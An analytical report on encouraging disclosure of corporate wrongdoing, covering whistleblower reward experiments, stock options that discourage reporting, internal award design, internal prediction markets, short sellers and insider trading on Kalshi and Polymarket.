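People who would report out of duty may be put off if payment makes them feel like paid informers. Psychologists call this crowding out. Feldman and Lobel tested it in *The incentives matrix* (2010) with a survey about hypothetical wrongdoing, comparing rewards with legal duties and protection. As Nyreröd and Spagnolo summarise the results, a $1,000 reward slightly reduced reporting, while a $1 million reward increased it. Among people who felt no moral need to report, a low reward did worse than offering protection or imposing a duty. But survey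 respondents risk nothing, and they may describe how they would like to act rather than how they would act.

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, used real money in an experiment with 471 participants at a Californian university. Some formed firms of one manager and two employees, who first did team exercises to build loyalty. The manager could break the rules to double the firm's shared fund, but doing so cost each of six people playing the public $1. Employees said in advance whether they would report a manager who did this. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. In some sessions the whistleblower also received a $5 reward, for a net gain of $2.50.

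Butler and colleagues also varied whether the public knew that the offence had cost them money, and whether they could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face.

| Share of employees willing to report | No reward | $5 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of harm, no messages | 19% | 59% |
| Public unaware of harm, messages allowed | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of harm, no messages | 23% | 21% |
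| Public aware of harm, messages allowed | 18% | 57% |

Rewards raised reporting by 31 to 40 percentage points in three of the four settings, but made no difference in the fourth, where the public knew about the harm but couldn't respond. Butler and colleagues hadn't predicted this exception, and speculate that employees may have turned down the money to prove to themselves that they were loyal. Each percentage is based on only 20 to 34 employees, so the exception needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

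Public approval increased reporting only when people were also paid. When there was a reward and the public knew about the harm, letting the public send messages of approval or disapproval raised reporting from 21% to 57%. When the public didn't know about the harm, messages tended to reduce reporting, presumably because employees expected disapproval. An employer that keeps a whistleblower's identity secret gives up whatever encouragement public approval would provide. The experiment couldn't test whether rewards cause false accusations, because a report had no effect unless the manager had broken the rules.

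Small payments for reporting colleagues backfired in a field experiment. Fiorin, in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, asked employees of Afghanistan's education ministry to report confidentially on whether their colleagues came to work. Some were offered money, and some saw examples of the penalties that absentees might face. He found that an aversion to being paid for harming others could reverse the reward's effect. Nyreröd and Spagnolo put the reward at as little as $1.30. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* also found, in another experiment, that incentives can discourage reporting in some contexts.

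These results are a poor guide to American government awards, which start at about $100,000. South Korea's competition authority was disappointed by the reports it received and raised its maximum reward from $19,000 in 2002 to $2.8 million in 2012. Research described in *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, suggests that awards can also be too large, although a $1 million reward still increased reporting in Feldman and Lobel's survey. People who dislike being paid can decline an award, as one Deutsche Bank employee did.

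### Waiting for a larger fine

When an award is a share of the penalty, a whistleblower may earn more by letting the fraud grow. Suppose a fraud would bring a $4 million penalty today or $6 million in a year, and the whistleblower gets 20%. She would receive $800,000 now or $1.2 million later. Waiting earns her more on average only if she has more than a two-thirds chance of still being the first to report.

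If each of nine other witnesses has an independent 5% chance of reporting during the year, she has a 63% chance of still being first, so she should report now. With only one other witness, her chance is 95%, and waiting is worth $1.14 million on average. Competition between witnesses therefore does less to prevent delay when few people know the facts. If the SEC cut her share from 20% to 10% for the delay, reporting now would be better in either case.

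The temptation is strongest just below the SEC's $1 million threshold, where reporting today earns nothing. Traders who profit from harm can face a similar temptation.

It isn't clear how often people delay reporting to get a larger award. Nyreröd and Spagnolo reply to this objection by pointing to competition between witnesses, the SEC's penalties for delay and the high rate of internal reporting, but they cite no study that measures how rewards affect the wait. The awards that the SEC has cut for delay don't show how often people hold out for more money, because people also delay out of fear or doubt. A better test would compare how long witnesses took to report before and after a reward became available.

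### How equity can buy silence

Employers also give staff financial reasons to keep quiet, sometimes without meaning to. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. Suppose an accountant has 10,000 options to buy at $20 when the shares trade at $35. She could make $150,000 by using them and selling the shares. If she exposes a fraud and the price falls to $18, her options become worthless. Her colleagues lose money too, and may blame her. If she is fired, she could also lose any options that she can't use until she has worked there longer.

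All of this can happen even if her contract doesn't mention silence. OpenAI's former exit agreements, by contrast, explicitly tied departing employees' equity to a promise not to criticise the company.

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, found that companies misreporting their finances granted ordinary employees more stock options than other companies did, and more than they themselves granted in other years. Misreporting companies that granted more options were also more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations. Fortune (2017) reports that the increase was 14%, in a sample of 663 companies that faced litigation over misreporting between 1996 and 2011.

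The pattern doesn't prove that executives set out to buy silence. Companies may grant more options because they are growing quickly, and they may also be tempted to exaggerate their results because of that growth. In a published discussion of the study, Sloan calls the evidence "largely circumstantial" and finds parts of it puzzling. Research summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019) suggests that monitors pay closer attention to financial reporting when ordinary employees receive large equity grants, which would work against fraud.

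A stake in the company can even encourage some reports. Butler and colleagues cite an experiment in which profit-sharing led workers to report colleagues who shirked. Shirking reduces everyone's profits immediately, whereas a hidden accounting fraud can keep the share price up for years. How soon employees can sell their shares probably matters too. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* cites a study in which unrestricted shares made whistleblowing less likely. An employee who must hold shares for five years has more reason to want a fraud stopped early than one who can sell next month and may hope to get out before it is discovered.

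### Paying staff for internal reports

An employer could pay for reports that government programmes don't cover, such as an engineer's warning about a dangerous but legal design. There is very little evidence on how well this works. Dey and colleagues cite two studies, one of internal auditors and one of MBA students, in which people were more willing to report when offered an incentive. Kelly, Lennard and Tian tested prosocial rewards, which benefit other people instead of the whistleblower, and found that they made reporting more likely than no reward did and motivated people no less than cash. None of these studies counted the true reports, false accusations and cases of retaliation at a company that paid its staff for reports. Some employers may run such schemes privately, but published results are hard to find.

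Employees would also weigh an internal award against the cost of speaking up. Dey and colleagues estimate that whistleblowers' annual incomes were $5,500 to $6,500 lower than those of similar colleagues up to ten years after they sued. The estimate is rough because the researchers inferred income from the neighbourhoods where people lived. On that estimate, a $20,000 award would cover less than four years of lost income. It is also far less than the accountant's $150,000 in options.

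Software companies have more experience of paying people to report problems, through bug bounties. Suppose a security researcher discovers that changing a number in a web address reveals another customer's bill. She sends the company the steps, and an engineer repeats them without needing to trust her or know her name. The company then pays her according to how serious the flaw is.

Some safety concerns would suit a bounty because another engineer can check them, for example by repeating a pump's pressure test. But an engineer can't check in the same way whether a manager ordered staff to falsify the result. Bounty hunters are also usually outsiders, so the company can't fire them or block their promotion. Paying insiders for flaws creates a temptation outsiders rarely have, since a programmer could plant a flaw and ask a friend to report it.

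### Designing an internal award

The accused manager and his superiors shouldn't decide who gets paid. Even executives who did nothing wrong may resist an award because it shows that the company knew about a problem, which could help someone suing it. A panel that includes outsiders would have less reason to refuse. The company could also put a fixed sum into a fund each year and give whatever remains to charity, so that it wouldn't save money by rejecting claims.

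The panel must decide whether to pay only for reports that investigators confirm. If an engineer thinks there is a 30% chance of confirmation, a $20,000 award is worth $6,000 to her on average, and she may get nothing for an honest warning that nobody can prove. Paying for any specific report made in good faith would avoid this, but it would also encourage many weak reports. If the company kept those payments small, it might run into the crowding out that Feldman and Lobel found at $1,000. A reasonable compromise would be a modest charitable donation for a useful good-faith report and a substantial cash award for a confirmed one. Setting the cash award in advance, rather than tying it to the size of the loss, would remove the incentive to let harm grow.

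Paying the award can expose the whistleblower, because a manager may see an unexplained bonus in the payroll records. A company with 150 engineers could disguise the award by giving the same bonus to 15 others at random, so that a manager with no other clues would see 16 names. But if he already knew that one of three people had reported and received an award, there would be an 81% chance that neither of the other two got a random bonus, which would identify the whistleblower. It would be safer for an outside law firm to pay her from a separate account, so that the award never appears on the company's payroll.

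## Can an internal prediction market reveal a hidden problem?

An employer that pays for reports has to decide which ones deserve the money, but a prediction market avoids that decision because an employee who trades on what she knows profits if she turns out to be right. Google, Ford, Hewlett-Packard and many other companies have run such markets for their staff, mostly to forecast sales and deadlines. The prices have often been somewhat more accurate than other forecasts. A market is much less likely to expose a problem that only a few people know about, especially if one of them wants to hide it.

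### How a subsidised market works

Suppose an engineer wants to bet that her company's new pump will cause a serious incident. In an ordinary betting market, someone has to take the other side, and a colleague who knows she tested the pump would be foolish to do so. Traders as a group also can't make money, because every dollar one wins comes from another. Abramowicz and Henderson (2007), in *Prediction Markets for Corporate Governance*, expect that companies would have to subsidise their markets for this reason.

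A company can run an internal prediction market with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and whose losses the company covers. The economist Robin Hanson designed the best-known version. Hanson (2007) explains in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that anyone can replace the market's current probability with their own. They gain if their number proves more accurate than the one they replaced, and lose if it proves less accurate.

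To a trader, this looks like buying shares. A "yes" share pays $1 if the event happens, and a "no" share pays $1 if it doesn't. The program sets prices with a cost function:

cost = *b* × ln(e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

Here *y* and *n* are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares that traders hold, and ln is the natural logarithm. A trader pays the amount by which her purchase raises the cost. The company chooses *b* in advance. With a larger *b*, it takes more shares to move the price, so a trader can buy more before the price reaches her own estimate. She can therefore earn more, and the company can lose more.

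Suppose the company sets *b* at $1,000 and opens the market at 5%. (The program does this by starting as if traders already held 2,944 "no" shares.) The engineer has seen some worrying test results and thinks there is a 30% chance of a serious incident. Her first share costs about 5 cents, and each purchase raises the price of the next. She stops at 30 cents, because she would expect to lose money on any share that cost more. By then she has bought 2,097 shares, for which she pays

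1,000 × ln(8.14 + 19) − 1,000 × ln(1 + 19) ≈ $305

where 8.14 is e^(2,097/1,000) and 19 is e^(2,944/1,000). If the incident happens, she receives $2,097, a gain of about $1,792. If it doesn't, she loses the $305. On her own estimate of the risk, her expected profit is

(0.30 × $1,792) − (0.70 × $305) ≈ $324

The company loses the most, about $2,996 (1,000 × ln(1/0.05)), if the incident happens after traders have pushed the price almost to 100%. If there is no incident, it loses at most about $51. These limits hold however many people trade, because the program's loss depends only on the opening price, the closing price and the outcome. If the company believed the opening figure of 5%, it should expect to lose at most about $199.

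### A small profit for a large risk

The engineer's expected profit of $324 is tiny compared with the cost of retaliation. The manager in the earlier example faced a 20% chance of losing $500,000, and $324 would make up for only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of that loss.

Trading may be safer than reporting if the company keeps traders' names secret. But the program can't pay traders without recording who holds the shares. A sudden jump in price could also point to the few people who saw the test results, just as an unsigned report could.

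The company could raise *b* until the market paid enough to cover the manager's expected loss of $100,000.

| | *b* = $1,000 | *b* = $309,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's stake | $305 | $94,000 |
| Payout if the incident happens | $2,097 | $648,000 |
| Engineer's expected profit | $324 | $100,000 |
| Company's largest loss | $2,996 | $926,000 |

Few engineers could stake $94,000, and most of those who could would hate a 70% chance of losing it. The larger market would also pay the engineer $648,000 if the pump failed badly, which would give her a strong reason not to fix it.

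*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models how traders inside a company can influence the outcome they have bet on. Abramowicz and Henderson are less worried. They point out that someone could already bet against General Motors shares and then blow up one of its factories, and that the stakes in prediction markets would be much smaller. Their reply is fair for a market with a *b* of $1,000, but weaker for one that pays enough to offset the loss of a career.

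A manager could also use a small market to hide the warning. After the engineer pushes the price to 30%, the manager can buy "no" shares until it falls back to 5%. If he agrees with her about the risk, he loses $324 on average, which he may accept to protect a bonus that depends on the launch.

Defenders of prediction markets answer that manipulation attracts better-informed traders. Once the price is back at 5%, the engineer can buy again and expect another $324. Abramowicz and Henderson cite a laboratory experiment in which giving some traders a reason to manipulate the price generally made it more accurate, because others could profit by correcting it. But somebody must have both the information and the money to trade against the manipulator. If three people know about the pump and two would rather not get involved, the engineer has to outspend her manager alone.

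### Three contracts that could carry a warning

A contract has to name an event that someone can later check. "The pump is unsafe" is too vague, so the company would need to choose a more specific event.

| Type of contract | Pays $1 if | What could mislead an observer |
|---|---|---|
| Missed safety milestone | The team doesn't complete the pump's pressure test by 30 June | The team might meet the date by doing a poor test |
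| Audit finding | An outside auditor reports by 31 December that someone altered a test result | The auditor might miss the alteration |
| Incident, conditional on release | The pump injures someone within a year of release | The company might release it only after getting good news |

The milestone contract is the easiest to run because everyone will know on 30 June whether the milestone was met. It is also the closest to contracts that companies have used. But traders may expect a delay because of a late delivery rather than a dangerous fault, and no one can tell which from the price alone.

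An audit contract is tied more directly to misconduct. Its price combines the chance that somebody altered a result with the chance that the auditor would notice. If traders think there is a 40% chance of tampering and that an auditor would catch half of all cases, a contract that pays $1 should trade at about 20 cents.

The auditor also has to investigate. Abramowicz and Henderson suggest that a company could commit to investigating, say, 10% of the lines in its accounts, chosen at random. Staff would bet on what an investigation of each line would find, and the company would refund the bets on lines it didn't choose. The same approach could work for test records, but the engineer would have a 90% chance of a refund, which would cut her expected profit from $324 to about $32.

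They propose to avoid these refunds by running two markets. The first is heavily subsidised and pays traders according to the price in a second market, which opens shortly before the company draws the lines at random. The early traders then get paid whether or not the company investigates. However, their profit depends on what later traders think rather than on what happened. Ford ran some markets that settled on their own final prices, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, describe these as beauty contests with more than one equilibrium. If traders all expect a reassuring price, their trades can produce that price even if the record is false.

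The incident contract is a conditional market, in which trades count only if the company makes a stated decision. The Tony Blair Institute's *A Prediction (Worth Testing)* (2022) gives the example of a school board choosing between three programmes to improve literacy. The board opens a market for each programme on whether test scores would rise under it, adopts the programme with the highest price, and voids all trades in the other two markets. The pump's maker could open one market on injuries if it releases the pump in October and another if it tests for three more months. If the prices were 30% and 8%, traders would seem to think the extra testing reduced the risk by 22 percentage points.

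That comparison can mislead, because a decision may reveal what managers know. Abramowicz and Henderson describe a company that might sell a major asset. Traders may expect a lower share price if it sells, even if selling is wise, because they think managers would sell only if the company was in trouble. Abramowicz and Henderson expect such cases to be rare at large public companies.

With the pump, the error could make an early release look safer than it is. Suppose one last test is due before October, and it is equally likely to go well or badly. The chance of an injury is 10% if the test goes well and 50% if it goes badly, so the overall risk is 30%. If traders expect managers to release the pump only after a good result, the price will be 10%. A manager who cited that price as a reason to skip the test would be mistaken, because the risk of releasing the pump untested is 30%.

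Rare disasters pose a further difficulty. Suppose the market opens at 0.1% and the engineer thinks the true risk is 0.3%, three times the company's estimate. That difference may matter a lot if the accident could kill hundreds of people, yet with a *b* of $1,000 her expected profit is about $1.30. Traders would also learn little from one year's result, because an accident is very unlikely under either estimate.

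### The case for markets in corporate governance

Abramowicz and Henderson, both law professors, saw these markets as a remedy for bad news getting lost on its way up a company. A division head summarises what dozens of people have told her, her boss summarises her summary, and either can leave out something embarrassing. They argue that in Enron, WorldCom and other scandals of the period, some people hid valuable information from the managers and directors who needed it.

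They thought whistleblowing law was a poor solution. Employees may bring frivolous charges to make money or save their jobs if the law protects whistleblowers too generously, and they stay quiet if it protects them too little. They also argued that an employee who thinks her supervisor has made an honest mistake is unlikely to go over his head. In an anonymous market, she could bet against his forecast without confronting him.

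In one of Abramowicz and Henderson's examples, a chief executive suspects that some executives have been moving sales from one period to another. He could open a market on whether the company will have to correct its published earnings. He could also open markets on whether an investigation would find wrongdoing in particular groups, and use the prices to decide where to send investigators first. Abramowicz and Henderson expected most frauds to come out eventually, so traders could profit if the contracts lasted long enough. They hoped that regulators would encourage companies to experiment, and perhaps one day require some of these markets.

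The best argument for an internal prediction market is that traders don't need to prove anything. An accountant who has noticed several odd invoices may have too little evidence for a hotline report but enough to think that a market price implying a 5% chance of an accounting correction is too low. If twenty colleagues have each noticed something different, their trades could reveal a pattern that none of them could see alone.

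Abramowicz and Henderson concede that markets work less well when very few people have the information, as with fraud. A handful of employees may not have enough money to move the price far. Abramowicz and Henderson suggest that these employees could borrow, or sell what they know to wealthier outside traders. At the insurer Equity Funding, an insider's tip led a broker's clients to sell their shares, which helped expose a fraud.

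That remedy gives up much of what made the market attractive. An employee who sells information has to convince a stranger that it is true, probably by showing him documents. He might then reveal who she is or, as the paper acknowledges, trade on the information without paying her. She could have taken the same documents to a regulator, who might at least have a legal duty to protect her.

They want employees to be able to bet against their superiors anonymously and without fear, but they also suggest that companies could discourage manipulation in internal markets by threatening to punish anyone caught doing it. Officials can't carry out that threat unless they can find out who traded, and a manager who dislikes a falling price may well accuse pessimistic traders of manipulation.

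### Auctioning a company's secrets

Hanson later proposed a different way to get inside information into prices. In *Firm Inside Info Auctions*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he suggests that a company hold a monthly auction whose winner would hear the company's most important private plans and could trade on them. Bidders would have to show that they would be heavily liable if they leaked anything. Investors would see the effect on the share price without learning the plans, and the company would keep the auction revenue.

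Suppose a drug company privately expects to cancel its main product. A trader pays $2 million to attend that month's briefing, hears the news and sells the shares. The price falls, so other investors can tell that something is wrong, but competitors don't learn which product has failed. Hanson adds that the company could admit two or three winners, so that they would compete to trade on the information quickly.

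This could help shareholders learn what executives already know, but it would do much less to help executives learn what an engineer knows. The people giving the briefing can reveal only what has reached them, and if they have been hiding a fraud, they would presumably leave it out. An auction could even do harm if investors took the winner's calm as evidence that there was no hidden problem.

The law is another obstacle. Hanson notes that companies currently have two main ways to release information, a public announcement or leaks through insider trading, which is formally banned. In an earlier paper, *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* (2007), he argues that rules against insider trading may also discourage companies from trying prediction markets. Abramowicz and Henderson thought that most internal contracts would fall outside those rules because the contracts aren't shares, but they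 were less sure about the regulation of other financial contracts. Google avoided running markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue, because of this legal problem.

### What company markets have forecast

Companies have tried prediction markets many times since the 1990s. The evidence ranges from planned experiments to stories about a single project.

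| Company | What employees forecast | Type of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | Whether a software project would be on time | Experiment | Traders expected a delay; planning tools didn't |
| Hewlett-Packard | Product sales | Experiment | Market usually beat official forecasts |
| Ford | Weekly car sales | Company's own market | Squared error 26% below the expert's |
| Google | Demand for its products | Company's own market | Squared error 27% below a rough expert forecast |
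| Koch Industries | Economic figures | Company's own market | Squared error 8–9% below rough expert forecasts |
| Eli Lilly | Success of six drugs | Press account | Traders picked the three most successful |

The Siemens result comes closest to revealing a hidden problem. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, by Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, quotes a summary of the experiment, which Gerhard Ortner described in 1998. Traders concluded that the company would definitely miss its deadline, while its usual planning tools suggested it could still finish on time. But one missed deadline is a small sample, and many people working on late software know it is late.

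Advocates also tell a story about a market at Microsoft where traders signalled that a product would be delayed. Cowgill and Zitzewitz report that Microsoft did run markets on whether projects would finish on time, but the story about the delay is an anecdote and can't show how often such warnings were false.

At Hewlett-Packard, Kay-Yut Chen and Charles Plott gave employees real money to trade on future sales. Hanson says the market beat the official forecast six times out of eight, whereas Abramowicz and Henderson say it did so 15 times out of 16 in one experiment and six out of ten in another. The difference matters because a market no better than the official forecast would win at least six of eight independent comparisons by luck about 14% of the time, but would almost never win 15 of 16.

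Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied far more trades, from 270 markets at Google from 2005 to 2007, 149 at Ford in 2010, and 1,345 at Koch Industries, an American maker of basic materials, from 2008 to 2013. The published version, *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), calls Koch "Firm X". The companies set up these markets for their own purposes, so the results reflect ordinary use better than a researcher's experiment would. But nobody randomly assigned questions to markets or experts.

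Ford's prediction market had a mean squared error about a quarter lower than that of the company's expert sales forecaster. This measure averages the squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes, so large misses count heavily. A typical miss was about 14% smaller. This was the toughest comparison, since Ford relied on the expert's forecasts to plan production. But it covered only six types of vehicle over 13 weeks, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time.

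The results at Google and Koch are statistically stronger, but the markets there were compared with weaker forecasts. Neither company had an official forecast for the questions its staff traded on, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz inferred one from the ranges experts chose when writing the contracts. For example, a Gmail product manager might divide the possible number of new users into five equally likely ranges, and the middle of the third range would serve as her forecast. She may have put less effort into this than Ford's forecaster put into predicting car sales.

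Ford also ran a less successful market in which employees predicted whether focus groups would like possible new features, such as a vacuum cleaner built into the car. Employees badly overestimated the appeal of features that had lukewarm support among traders. Ford changed the format after about two weeks, so nobody can tell whether the forecasts would have improved with practice.

The companies offered small financial incentives or none. Google spent $10,000 a quarter on prizes, or roughly $25 to $100 for each active trader, and awarded them by raffle, with more tickets for successful traders. Ford gave out several $100 gift certificates. Koch paid nothing but publicised its best traders. People will evidently share an opinion about sales for a chance at a gift certificate, but this is weak evidence that they would bet on a secret that could get them fired.

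### Optimism at Google

Google's traders were too optimistic, particularly about deadlines. The estimates by Cowgill and Zitzewitz imply that a project trading at 60% to finish on time had only about a one in three chance of doing so. They found no significant optimism in markets on demand for Google's products.

This bias is a serious problem for a contract on a missed safety milestone, which would also depend on whether a team finished its work. A director who saw a 60% chance of the pump's pressure test being completed on time might feel fairly comfortable, but if the company's staff were as optimistic as Google's, the test would more likely be late. The bias shrank as Google's traders gained experience and had largely disappeared by the end of the period.

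Some of the optimism seems to have reflected traders' mood. The day after Google's share price rose 2%, prices on outcomes that were good for the company were 3 to 4 percentage points higher. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), an earlier study of the same markets, also found that new employees tended to trade optimistically. Colleagues who sat within a few feet of each other made strongly correlated trades, so ten trades from the same corner of an office may contain much less information than ten from different buildings.

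Insiders' behaviour is more worrying for anyone hoping to uncover a secret. A project's workers and their friends made about 10% of the trades on it. They were more likely than others to bet on success, and these bets weren't systematically profitable. They may have been overconfident or wanted to impress their managers. Experienced programmers elsewhere at headquarters tended to bet against them and made the prices more accurate.

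This worked because many people outside a team could judge whether its software was likely to be late. They had seen other projects slip and could talk to colleagues, but they would have been far less able to tell whether someone on the team had falsified a test. In that case, the well-informed traders would be insiders, who tended to be too optimistic at Google, and there might be no informed outsiders to correct them. This is consistent with a review of laboratory markets, cited by Yagudin and colleagues, which found that prices reflected public information much better than private information.

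Even an accurate price is useful only if somebody acts on it. For six quarters, Google failed to hire a senior executive for an important new project, and traders were pessimistic about the goal throughout. One of Google's existing senior executives joked to staff that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". Managers then changed their plans for the team and made the hire that quarter. Cowgill and Zitzewitz wanted to test whether markets generally had this effect by randomly choosing which goals to cover, but Google had too few suitable goals for a reliable answer. Managers elsewhere closed or restricted some markets after receiving bad news.

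### No known market on misconduct

Cowgill and Zitzewitz give examples of prediction markets at more than a dozen companies, and none concerned misconduct. They sorted the company markets they knew of into six types: demand, project completion, product quality, outside events, possible decisions and fun. The quality contracts covered things like how good a voice call sounded on Google Talk. Eli Lilly's market came closer to safety, because its traders had to weigh toxicology data and clinical trials, but they were forecasting which drugs would succeed.

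Cowgill and Zitzewitz left out some examples for brevity and warn that companies may have run markets the two hadn't heard about. A company that ran a market on its own wrongdoing would have good reasons to keep it quiet, so a private one may well exist. But the sources for this report include no published record of one. Proposals continue to appear, and *Going Long on Social Impact Prediction Markets* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) suggests that such markets could give investors better information about companies' social commitments.

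A company could test the idea cheaply using audits it has already planned. Suppose it will check 50 randomly chosen test records in each of 20 departments. Before the audits start, staff could trade on how many faulty records the auditors will find in each department, while the compliance office makes its own forecasts. If the market prices were closer to the auditors' results than the office's forecasts were, employees would have revealed something the office didn't know. Such a test would mostly measure common problems, such as careless record-keeping. A single falsified result that three people knew about would probably be missing from both forecasts.

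## Do outside markets already pay insiders for bad news?

Outsiders can already make money by exposing a company and betting that its shares will fall, and short sellers have exposed frauds this way. Kalshi and Polymarket, the largest public prediction markets, now also give employees somewhere to trade on what they know. But none of the prediction-market insider trades reported in 2026 seems to have exposed wrongdoing.

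### Short sellers

A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. She might sell 100,000 borrowed shares at $40, then publish evidence that the company has invented customers. If the price falls to $25, she buys the shares back, returns them and keeps $1.5 million, minus the cost of borrowing. If investors don't believe her and the price rises to $55, she loses $1.5 million. She doesn't need a manager or a regulator to accept her report to profit from it, so short selling is the closest thing to a market-based reporting scheme in regular use.

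In 2011 Muddy Waters, a short-selling firm founded by Carson Block, accused the Chinese company Focus Media of fraud. The SEC later took action, and in March 2022 it awarded nearly $14 million to an unnamed person whose online report had prompted a successful case against a company and its chief executive (Orrick's *SEC awards $14 million to whistleblower* (2022)). Block's name became public when a former researcher, Kevin Barnes, sued him for half the money (Bloomberg Law's *Carson Block Sued Over $14 Million SEC Whistle-Blower Award* (2022)). Block called the claim meritless and sued Barnes for defamation (Bloomberg Tax's *Carson Block Sues Ex-Researcher Over SEC Whistle-Blower Claims* (2022)).

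A short seller can profit from the fall in the share price and also win a government reward, but the reward is slow and uncertain. The SEC at first refused to reward Block, and it gave nothing to a second person who had worked on the report but never contacted the agency directly (National Law Review's *SEC Awards $14 Million to Whistleblower After Reversing Initial Denial*). In August 2022, nearly 11 years after the report, Block said he still hadn't received any of the money (Law Street Media's *Whistleblower, or Opportunist?*).

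Block was an outsider, though. Short sellers can build a case from public filings and site visits, but they also talk to current and former employees, and American law makes it much safer for those employees to give away evidence of fraud than to sell it. The leading case is *Dirks v. SEC* (1983). The SEC had censured Ray Dirks, the securities analyst whose clients sold their shares in Equity Funding after an insider told him about fraud there. The Supreme Court sided with Dirks because his source had wanted to expose the fraud and had gained nothing personally. A source who sold the same tip would probably have breached a duty to shareholders, and a trader who knew about the payment could be liable too.

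A short seller also needs shares to sell, which rules out most private companies, hospitals and universities. She could instead bet against a private company's listed supplier. But if the supplier gets 5% of its revenue from that company, losing all of that business might lower its share price by only about 5%, and unrelated news could easily outweigh the fall.

Even a listed company's share price may barely respond to a safety concern. For a company worth $200 billion, a 10% chance of an accident that costs it $1 billion is an expected loss of $100 million, or 0.05% of its value. The accident might kill hundreds of people, but the share price reflects only what it would cost shareholders.

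### Paying for journalism with bets

Prediction markets could in principle extend short selling to subjects that have no shares. Astral Codex Ten's *Use Prediction Markets To Fund Investigative Reporting*, a blog post written during the 2021 race for mayor of New York, proposes that newspapers bet on an event, publish a story that changes its probability, and keep the profit. Traders then had about $25 million bet on Eric Adams, the favourite, on the exchange PredictIt. The post estimates that even a minor scandal might cut his chances by 1 or 2 percentage points, which would be worth $250,000 to $500,000, enough to hire a couple of reporters.

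That calculation is too optimistic. To make $250,000 from a one-cent change in price, a newspaper would need 25 million contracts that each pay $1, and buying that many would move the price before the story appeared. PredictIt also limited each trader to $850 per contract. At 20 cents each, that would buy 4,250 bets against Adams, and a two-point fall in his chances would earn the newspaper $85. The post assumes prediction markets could become as easy to trade in as stock markets, so its proposal depends on markets far larger than those that existed then.

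Readers of Astral Codex Ten tried to estimate how much money a market would need to fund investigative reporting. One considered a market on whether a military school would fire its head. If a damning story raised the odds by 10 percentage points, the school would have to put in about ten times what it wanted the reporter to earn. If only one month-long investigation in twelve found anything, that one story would have to pay a year's salary, so the school would need a market of about $1 million for each senior employee. The reader thought the school might be able to do this, since it would usually get most of the money back. Another reader compared the revenue of financial news companies with the size of the stock market and concluded that a $1 million market might support only $500 of reporting a year.

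Several readers pointed out that an invented scandal could pay as well as a real one, because the contract depends on whether Adams loses, not on whether the story is true. According to the post, traders would stop believing a newspaper that had been wrong a couple of times. But a publisher willing to lose its reputation could still place one very large bet and publish a lie.

Another reader asked what would happen if a journalist discovered that nobody was inspecting Florida's apartment buildings properly. A bet that a building will collapse loses if the story leads the owners to repair it. The journalist could sell before the repairs, while traders were still alarmed, but would then profit from the alarm rather than from the lives saved. One reader thought the school would do better to offer a bounty for verified reports of misconduct, which it could already do without a market.

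### What insiders bet on

Public prediction markets have since grown much larger. Traders bet more than $260 billion on Kalshi in the first nine months or so of 2026, triple the total for 2025, according to KJZZ's *Kalshi taps former FBI agent to fight against money laundering* (2026). Several insiders have got into trouble for trading on these exchanges.

| Trader | Subject of the bets | Outcome by autumn 2026 |
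|---|---|---|
| OpenAI employee | Not disclosed | Dismissed |
| Google engineer | Google's list of the most-searched people of 2025 | Charged |
| US special forces soldier | The capture of Venezuela's president | Charged; pleaded not guilty |
| President Trump's teleprompter operator | Words in the president's speeches | Settled with regulators |

OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential company information "in connection with external prediction markets", according to a Wired article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company confirmed that it has a policy against such trading, but didn't disclose the employee's name or what they had traded.

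Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, claims to have found a wider pattern, though much less is known about it. Using each account's age, trading history and bet sizes, the firm flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider bets about OpenAI, going back to March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched a web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. After the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, another new account made over $16,000 by betting that he would return.

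The timing is suspicious, but Unusual Whales hasn't shown that any of these accounts belonged to OpenAI employees. Some new accounts will guess correctly by luck, and some traders may have noticed public clues. A better test would count how many similar clusters of new accounts bet on the wrong date.

The KPMG case, involving one of the four largest accounting firms, is also less settled than some headlines suggest. The Stochastic Parrot's *Roughly $22,000 of Near-Perfect Earnings Bets on KPMG's Audit Clients* (2026), an automated comparison of press coverage, found two separate stories. In one, the Wall Street Journal reported that federal authorities were investigating a KPMG employee over trading ahead of a company's earnings. News outlets later said charges were being prepared, but none had been filed by mid-September. In the other, 19 connected Polymarket accounts won 41 of 42 bets on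 the earnings of companies that KPMG audits, making about $22,000. Nobody has publicly linked those accounts to the employee.

A different count by Bitquery, a firm that analyses cryptocurrency data, found that the accounts won in 19 of 21 markets, which also makes their record look less remarkable. On clients of the other three firms, the same accounts paid about 75 cents for each $1 contract and won about as often as that price implied. If their KPMG bets also had a 75% chance of winning, luck alone would produce at least 41 wins in 42 independent bets about once in 12,000 tries, but at least 19 wins in 21 about 7% of the time. Several accounts betting on one company's results aren't making independent bets, so the second calculation may be closer to the truth. But it understates the evidence if the accounts paid less than 75 cents for the KPMG contracts.

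The bets that have been described all anticipated something that was about to become public anyway, such as a product launch, a list of popular searches or results, so the traders had no reason to tell anyone what they knew. A short seller publishes her evidence because the share price may not fall until she does, whereas someone who knows a launch date can buy quietly and wait for the company to announce it.

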